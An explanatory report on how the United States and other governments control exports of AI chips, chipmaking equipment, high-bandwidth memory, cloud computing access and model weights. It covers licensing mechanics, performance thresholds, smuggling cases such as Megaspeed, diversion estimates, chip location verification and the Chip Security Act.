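# Export and supply-chain controls on AI hardware, models and cloud access: how they are designed and how industry is consulted

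## The AI supply chain and the law of export control

Export controls are laws that let a government decide who abroad may receive particular goods, software or technical knowledge. For most of their history they covered weapons and "dual-use" items, commercial products that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and it has since restricted chipmaking machines, memory, computing power rented over a network and, on paper, some trained AI models. Other governments have their own controls, and several also limit which foreign AI products may enter their markets.

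The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the main American export control rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

Most AI controls apply to hardware, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Chips' computing power is also easy to measure, large data centres are hard to hide, and only a few firms can make the essential parts.

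### From chipmaking machine to user

The AI supply chain begins with the machines that print, etch and inspect circuits on silicon wafers. Five suppliers dominate this market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States accounted for 41% of the market's value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Atradius, a trade credit insurer, lists ASML, Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the firms on which AI hardware most depends. A government can require a licence for each machine, its spare parts and the work of the engineers who service it. If the United States, Japan or the Netherlands acts alone, buyers may find substitutes in the other two countries.

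A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes the logic wafers, which provide the part that does the arithmetic, for today's leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Phones and personal computers need advanced logic too. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025. So a government that wants to stop AI chips at the foundry has to make the foundry distinguish them from other advanced logic chips. BIS does this by presuming that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved or authorised status is a restricted data-centre chip unless the evidence shows otherwise, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

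High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor at high speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it, and TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. AI accounts for nearly the whole market. In 2025 the same four designers took more than 90%, by value, of both HBM and TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, so a licence requirement on HBM mainly affects AI chips and has little effect on phone makers. Chinese firms bought heavily until US controls closed the market to them. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone.

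Nvidia, in California, leads chip design. The American Action Forum, using Stanford's AI Index, attributes 67% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to Nvidia, 18% to Google and 11% to Amazon, with a small but growing share for Huawei of China. These figures appear to count chips by designer rather than owner, since Nvidia sells most of its chips. Because a designer sets a chip's specification and knows its direct customers, a government can cap performance, require a licence for each sale, or attach conditions to the sales it approves.

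Control is weaker at the next stage of the supply chain, where server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, build the chips into machines that distributors can resell several times. Diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a forbidden buyer, place or use, is hard to catch here because enforcers have no effective way to track AI chips at scale. Governments can require sellers to check buyers and report suspicious orders, or require that chips report their own location.

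The servers go into a data centre, and a cloud company rents out their computing power. The largest of these companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own many of their data centres, but smaller operators rent to them and compete with them. A customer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia without the chip ever entering China. To restrict that customer's access, a government has to regulate the service or the purpose for which the data centre bought its chips, as BIS did with its remote access rule of November 2026.

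The last two parties in the chain are the model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the user, our programmer in Nairobi. The developer holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a government might require a license to transfer them. BIS wrote such a requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. The programmer uses a hosted model and receives only its answers, not its weights, so a government that objects to this user must make the developer refuse service. The Trump administration did this in 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models.

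So few firms supply chipmaking equipment, advanced fabrication and memory that officials can deal with each one individually. Far more companies handle servers and rented computing power, and a popular model has millions of users. Controls near the start of the chain are therefore easier to enforce, but they are blunt because they affect every later use of the chips. A government can target a particular customer with controls closer to the user, provided someone knows who that customer is.

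### How a US export control works

BIS's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide within the EAR, bases an exporter's obligations on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. These facts matter only if the item is "subject to the EAR". US-origin items generally are, wherever they are located, but publicly available technology and software are generally excluded. This exclusion matters when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

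**Classification.** The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, in which 3 denotes electronics and A denotes equipment, assemblies and components. Exporters may classify their own products, in which case they are responsible for mistakes, or ask BIS, which must reply. Chips are also exported inside other goods. In October 2023, BIS replaced a vague catch-all with specific ".z" paragraphs in nine ECCNs, so that exporters can see which computers and other products share the chip's restrictions (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99.

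**Destination.** An ECCN gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. For most entries, the exporter checks those reasons against the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons, where an "X" in the relevant cell means that the export needs a licence. Some entries, including those for AI chips, specify destinations themselves instead. The AI chip entries most often refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

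**End use and end user.** Even an EAR99 item may need a licence if the recipient or the purpose is forbidden. The end uses in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) include military intelligence, supercomputers and the making of advanced chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a sale of AI chips needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs one.

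**The licence decision.** An exporter that needs a licence first checks for a licence exception, a standing authorisation for transactions that meet stated conditions. Exceptions rarely cover transactions restricted by end-use and end-user controls. If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. When the agencies disagree, the dispute can go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a body of assistant secretaries that decides by majority vote, according to BIS's *Part 772*. If BIS plans to refuse the licence, it sends the applicant a letter with its reasons and refuses 45 days later unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

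Whether an exporter gets a licence depends heavily on the review policy, which sets officials' starting point for considering an application. Under a "presumption of denial" the application is likely to be refused, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still required a licence, so a reader who looked only at the control list would have missed the change.

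**Knowledge.** Several controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. Under the EAR, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. BIS infers such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with a supplier of electronic design automation, the software used to lay out chips. BIS's part of the settlement, over the firm's exports to China, was based on what the firm had reason to know, and Carlson reads this as an escalation from cases built on actual knowledge alone.

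The **foreign direct product rule** lets BIS control an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold to a Chinese buyer, even if the chip never enters the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall within the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. For advanced computing, the item must also match one of the listed chip or computer entries and meet a destination test, which Morrison Foerster notes now extends worldwide. American tools are so common in advanced chip plants that the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip. The exporter must still work out whether a particular sale of a chip within the EAR needs a licence. A separate *de minimis* test covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of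 controlled US parts or software.

Technology can count as exported without leaving the country, which is called a **deemed export**. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a firm in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer from China who is on a US work visa, it has exported them to China. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees. It also does not cover releases of object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

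**"Is informed" letters.** BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. The letter identifies the transactions that now need a licence and binds the recipient immediately, without a public rule or comment period. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS published its first general rule on AI chips. Officials value the speed of these letters, but competitors who haven't received one aren't bound by the requirement, and outsiders learn of it only if the recipient discloses it.

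### Measuring a chip

To restrict powerful chips and leave ordinary ones alone, BIS needs a number. It uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each value. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is almost the same (1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800). Multiplying by bit length therefore prevents a designer from avoiding the limit by quoting speed at a different precision.

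A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the top tier, 3A090.a. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by combining many smaller chips, so BIS also uses performance density, roughly TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The controls do not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so many gaming cards are exempt.

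For a whole shipment or data centre, the exporter adds up the TPP of every chip. The remote access rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. TPP measures peak arithmetic speed but not memory, which often limits how fast a chip can serve a large model. That is one reason BIS controls HBM separately.

### What the controls are for

Whether a control works depends on what it is meant to achieve, and governments give several aims that do not always agree.

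Since 2022, the main American aim has been to deny China the computing power needed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Morrison Foerster describes a long effort to keep that computing power from companies headquartered in China, for both military and civilian use. The policy succeeds to the extent that China has less capability than it would have had otherwise. The American Action Forum expects the controls to delay China at best. It points to the Cold War controls that the United States coordinated with its allies, which slowed their adversaries but didn't stop them from acquiring technology, and to the strong models that the Chinese company DeepSeek has built with limited computing power.

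Governments also want to prevent misuse. BIS (2025) presents its chip rules as a guard against malicious "state and non-state" actors. Hardware controls work less well against small groups because some narrow models could be dangerous and still need little computing power, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

A commercial lead is another goal, and it conflicts with denial. When BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule, it also promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Refusing a sale may deprive a Chinese laboratory of chips but also give Huawei a customer. Officials who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether the refusal was a success, depending on whether they value denial or market share.

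Governments protect their own networks by restricting the technology that comes in. Officials who bar a foreign chatbot from government devices want to prevent data leaks and avoid depending on a supplier they distrust. The ban can fully achieve both aims without slowing the foreign developer.

| Layer | Tools that act on it | What brings them into play |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Item licences; end-use controls; foreign direct product rule | Sale or servicing of a machine for a restricted country or an advanced chip plant |
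| Foundry | Presumption that advanced logic chips are restricted; foreign direct product rule | An order from a designer without approved or authorised status |
| Memory and packaging | Item licences for HBM; the foundry presumption, which also binds packaging firms | Sale of HBM to a restricted buyer; packaging of an advanced logic chip |
| Chip designer | TPP and density thresholds; licence conditions; "is informed" letters; deemed-export licences | Sale of a chip above the threshold; release of controlled designs to a foreign national |
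| Server maker | ECCNs for computers that contain restricted chips; checks on buyers | Sale or resale of a server, or signs of diversion |
| Data centre | End-use controls; conditions on approved exports; inspections | Purchase of chips to serve a restricted customer, or a later change of use |
| Cloud company | Remote access controls; know-your-customer rules | Rental of computing power to a restricted customer |
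| Model developer | Licences for model weights; deemed-export licences for source code | Transfer of weights abroad; release of source code to a foreign national |
| User of a hosted model | Access limits by nationality, location or ownership; bans on foreign products in government or national markets | A request for access from abroad; use of a foreign model at home |

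## Controls on chip factories, memory and shipments to third countries

BIS has written controls against several ways a Chinese laboratory might get around a ban on buying restricted chips, often after buyers had already used those methods. A Chinese factory might make a comparable chip. A chip designer might lower a product's specification until it falls under the limit, or lie about the chip to the foundry that makes it. A company in a third country might buy chips lawfully and ship them to China.

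### Equipment and memory

BIS restricted chipmaking equipment in the same October 2022 rule that restricted AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that manufacturers would find it "extremely challenging" to exceed the chip thresholds without American technology, software and tools. Withholding the tools therefore limits the chips China can make at home.

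An exporter needs a licence to send listed machines to China, or to send any unlisted machine or spare part that it knows a Chinese plant will use to make advanced chips. The October 2022 rule also restricted the activities of "US persons", so an American engineer may need a licence to service a machine in such a plant, even if the machine contains nothing American. Officials sometimes visit buyers to see how they use a product. The United States may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block those visits, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

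BIS can also put individual companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive specified items. In October 2023 it listed 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips, and in January 2025 it added 16 companies, 14 under China and two under Singapore. For the 13 developers, BIS applied a version of the foreign direct product rule, so a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea may need an American licence to make chips for them.

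BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more machines to the controls and created foreign direct product rules for equipment. A machine built outside the United States with American technology can now need an American licence to be shipped to a Chinese chip plant. The rule also clarified how the controls apply to software keys, the codes that unlock software tools. Dutch and Japanese suppliers are also subject to their own governments' controls.

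These equipment controls are hard to apply when a machine can make both older and advanced chips, as many can. An exporter that sells such a machine to a plant making older chips depends heavily on what the customer says about its production.

The December 2024 rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, under its own control-list entry, 3A090.c. Chinese firms that design their own AI processors still need this memory, so the rule can hold back Chinese AI chips without restricting the processors themselves. BIS released the rule on 2 December but gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply, which left Chinese firms time to stock up.

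### How Nvidia built a chip to fit under the limit

From October 2022, the first American limit on AI chips required a licence to export a chip to China if its computing power reached 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second condition because a fast connection is a sign that a chip belongs in a training cluster, where thousands of chips train a large model together and constantly pass results to each other.

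Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections run at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, keeping the same TPP but cutting the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, the A800 needed no licence.

The slower connection made the chips somewhat less useful for training, but engineers can arrange a training run so that chips exchange less data. BIS concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023, it dropped connection speed from the test. The A800's TPP of 4,992 was then enough to restrict it, about a year after Nvidia began selling it.

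Chip designers will get under a threshold by giving up whichever feature matters least to the customer. If a rule applies only to chips that meet two conditions, a designer can avoid it by missing just one. BIS responded in 2023 by measuring a chip's arithmetic performance, which a designer cannot cut without making the chip less useful, and by adding the performance density test. It also began to monitor chips just under the main limit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, which requires sellers of certain chips in this range to notify the government.

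### What a foundry has to presume

A performance threshold works only if the company shipping a chip knows whether the chip exceeds it. Nvidia knows this about its own products, but a foundry making another firm's design may not. BIS found that contracts could bar foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to assess even with the file. A customer could also order a chip that appears to fall below the threshold from the foundry, then have a packaging company build it into a product that exceeds the threshold.

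BIS began in October 2023 with a warning sign that required foundries to investigate any product that would contain more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025 BIS had determined that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which the warning sign did not cover, could also exceed the performance limit. It had also seen what it called "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

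BIS reversed the burden of proof, so the foundry now assumes that an advanced chip is restricted and relies on facts it can check itself. Lee (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, describes the routes and how BIS narrowed them in November 2026.

1. The foundry looks at the manufacturing process. A logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer falls under the presumption.
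2. The foundry presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the top tier of restricted chips, and that its designer means it for data centres, so the exemption that covers many gaming cards does not apply.
3. The foundry checks the designer's status. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the rule's criteria for an "authorised" one, the presumption falls away.
4. If the designer has neither status, the foundry checks where the designer and its ultimate parent are based. For designers in most countries, two other routes remain. The foundry can do its own verification, or a packaging company approved by BIS can package the chip and confirm that the finished product has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.
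5. If no route is available, the chip keeps its presumed classification, and the foundry needs a licence wherever BIS requires one for a chip of that class.

The 30-billion-transistor limit is well below the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Because the limit applies to the total in the finished package, it also covers customers who order several small chips and join them later.

The November 2026 change affects the fourth step. A designer can no longer use the foundry's verification or the approved packager if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or a country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. Suppose a small firm in Singapore orders a chip with 20 billion transistors from Samsung. Before the change, an approved packager could count the transistors and clear the chip. Now the firm needs approved or authorised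 status, or Samsung has to treat its product as a restricted data-centre chip. A similar firm in Germany can still rely on the count.

According to Lee, the controls are meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into pieces that each fall under the limit. The burden falls on honest small designers, who were the main users of the routes BIS closed, and may also fall on the foundries and packagers that served them. BIS had approved 24 packaging companies worldwide, six of them South Korean, including Samsung.

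Designers apply to BIS for approval, and a group of officials called the End-user Review Committee decides. In April 2026, BIS extended the application deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days (BIS, 2026).

### Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

These controls do not prevent a finished Nvidia chip from being transferred after it lawfully leaves the factory. Since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to receive advanced chips in any country, as BIS's guidance of May 2026 confirms. A Chinese buyer therefore has a reason to work through a company that appears to belong to someone else. That company can smuggle the chips into China or rent them to the buyer over a network. Such rental was generally legal until November 2026.

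US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, did both. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, pieces the case together from press reports. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. *New York Times* reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

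The evidence for rental is much stronger than the evidence for smuggling. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, although it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A chip missing from an audit may be in China or in a warehouse nobody has checked. Audits would be easier if chips reported their own location.

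The Justice Department has taken over the Megaspeed investigation from the Commerce Department. Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, reported that restricted servers had turned up in a Chinese data centre. This press report covers one site and does not establish what happened to Megaspeed's missing chips.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, OBON, a Bangkok company in the case, received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. In August 2025 American authorities arrested two Chinese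 nationals in California for allegedly smuggling chips worth tens of millions of dollars. No court has yet tested these accusations, though it is hard to find an innocent explanation for sending so many servers to a country with so little capacity to run them.

Buyers inside China face less risk. The hardware review outlet GamersNexus interviewed middlemen, users and repair shops there for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), and found people trading restricted chips openly because the trade breaks American law but not Chinese law. American investigators therefore have to catch the chips before they reach China.

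The firmest official statement about smuggling as a whole came in January 2025, when BIS said, without giving a number, that its controls had been effective but had "not entirely prevented" diversion to China and other destinations.

### How many chips have reached China

Outside estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things. The Megaspeed figure of 50,000 is the number of chips imported minus the number an auditor could find, and Nvidia disputes what it implies. Two people who know Alice Huang gave a larger figure to *The Information*, a technology news site. They said she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The dollar value and the chip count are at least consistent with each other, since they imply about $31,000 per chip, close to the $34,000 implied by Megaspeed's purchases.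 But the count comes from two unnamed people and may include some of Megaspeed's chips.

The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) state that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. Newer chips use more than that once servers and cooling are included, so the number of chips would probably be lower even if the gigawatt figure is right.

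In its own records, SemiAnalysis sees far more AI chips leaving the countries that make them than it can find in data centres outside China. It supports this with public trade statistics, in which China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so when a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia.

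That gap shows that servers take indirect routes, but many servers contain no restricted chips. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the researchers argue that only AI servers can explain such high values. On this basis they estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

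By a rough calculation, the public data account for about a seventh of the SemiAnalysis total. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. If each holds eight chips, a common design, that makes 220,000 chips, or about 0.22 gigawatts at one kilowatt each. If the chips are restricted, this is still a serious quantity of smuggling. The rest of the SemiAnalysis total would have to come from earlier years, routes that trade statistics miss, or the firm's private data. Some of the trade may be lawful, since the United States began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of those chips had arrived by November 2026, too few to account for all of the trade.

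Grunewald's main estimate is that smuggled chips and chips rented from abroad together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. This helps judge whether the controls deny China computing power, but it is a poor measure of smuggling alone because much of the rental was legal. The evidence supports the conclusion that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but not yet the million or more that the highest figure implies.

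### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a distributor in Singapore needs a licence to resell servers to another company there. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

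The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or French competitor there needs one. To use the exclusion, the company that exports or transfers the chips must file reports with BIS. Officials can then compare the reported destinations with what inspectors find. A separate part of the rule restricts the use of data centres to serve Chinese customers, and it applies to American operators too.

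The effect on trade was quick. Nvidia asked the companies that build its servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to press reports gathered by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in the region that they would not ship even existing orders, and lenders paused financing for some data-centre projects.

Governments in the region were less willing to have their countries described as a risk. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore stressed its rule of law, said it did not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' laws, and began talks with American officials about the details. Malaysia went further, and *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for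 American firms but rejected limits on other investors. His position is almost the opposite of the rule, which exempts American firms and restricts the rest. BIS has some leverage in that dispute because it has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

The requirement's effect on smuggling will depend on where the chips start. It should make a purchase like Megaspeed's much harder, since BIS would know who the buyer was before the chips left. But SemiAnalysis believes the largest flow to China is of chips re-exported from the United States itself. A licence requirement for Malaysia does nothing about those, and smugglers who already ignore the requirement for China are unlikely to apply for a licence. Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. BIS appears to expect this, since the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries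 to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

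## Conditions attached to approved chip exports

BIS can approve a sale of AI chips to a country such as Malaysia or Brazil with conditions instead of refusing it. The conditions may concern the chip, the data centre that houses it or the policies of the buyer's government. Some have had little to do with security and have given the US government a share of the proceeds. Conditions protect against diversion only if someone can check compliance after the chip has been exported and act on violations.

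### Working out where a chip is

Location verification would let officials check where an exported chip is by timing a message.

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers for this purpose, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).
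3. The server checks the signature, stops the clock and converts the delay into a distance.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company reports that a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's signed reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. It is probably much closer than 600 kilometres, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables seldom run straight.

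A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes southern China, or next door on a congested network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how combining measurements from several landmark servers can narrow the area. Even then, Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, expects to locate a chip only to within tens to hundreds of miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but perhaps not northern Vietnam from the Chinese province across the border.

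The method also does not identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia that serves a laboratory in Beijing would pass every test.

An owner can avoid the test by disconnecting the chip, but Burga argues that this still helps investigators, because they can focus on the chips that have stopped responding. An owner can also delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive early. To pass off a chip in China as one in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put the key in another device in Malaysia. Burga thinks this would be very difficult at scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It warns in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that commercial chips' security features are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

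Estimates of how soon this could work also differ. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes a firmware update and a network of landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but allows two to four years. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the requirements, recalls Nvidia staff telling him in technical discussions that they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. It already offers customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence,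 that could indicate which country a chip is in. Locating chips is therefore probably feasible now if the customer is honest, but harder if the customer tampers with them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification for every AI chip that leaves the United States. The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The defence bill was not yet law when lawmakers released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026, but the House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

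The details below come from the version that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered in June, and negotiators may have changed some of them since. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips and the servers that contain them. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

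- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks through a landmark server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company might only have to account for its own chips in Japan, while a new reseller in Thailand might have to install location checks.

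Commerce would handle verification. It could check who owns a chip and where it is, keep a register of chips and their users, and demand information from anyone who designs, sells or guards chips. Anyone who broke the rules would face the penalties in ECRA, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. If investigators traced a chip to China, they could prosecute the people who moved it and stop further sales to the company that lost it. They could not switch the chip off, because the June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or any physical change to the hardware.

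The Chip Security Act became weaker as it moved through Congress. The original bill (Representative Huizenga's office, 2025) required licence holders to report promptly any credible information that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the main deadline grew from 180 days to one year. Rehman assumes that industry pressure was the cause but offers no evidence. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report failed checks, but by June the wording was only that the rule "may include" one.

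The June text also exempts chips inside the United States, where SemiAnalysis believes the largest smuggling route begins. A smuggler could buy servers for an American data centre and secretly ship them abroad with no location check in their chips, unless designers build one into every chip they make.

Some critics worry that the mechanisms will make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location verification could compromise the systems the chips run, in allied countries as well as the United States. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for government officials, as an example to avoid. Burga replies that a location check is a simple message that carries no private data and uses functions the chips already have. This addresses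 the worry about surveillance better than the worry about hacking, because even if the message is harmless, the software that responds to it and the channel for updating that software could still contain flaws that an attacker can use. Audits avoid this risk but take more staff.

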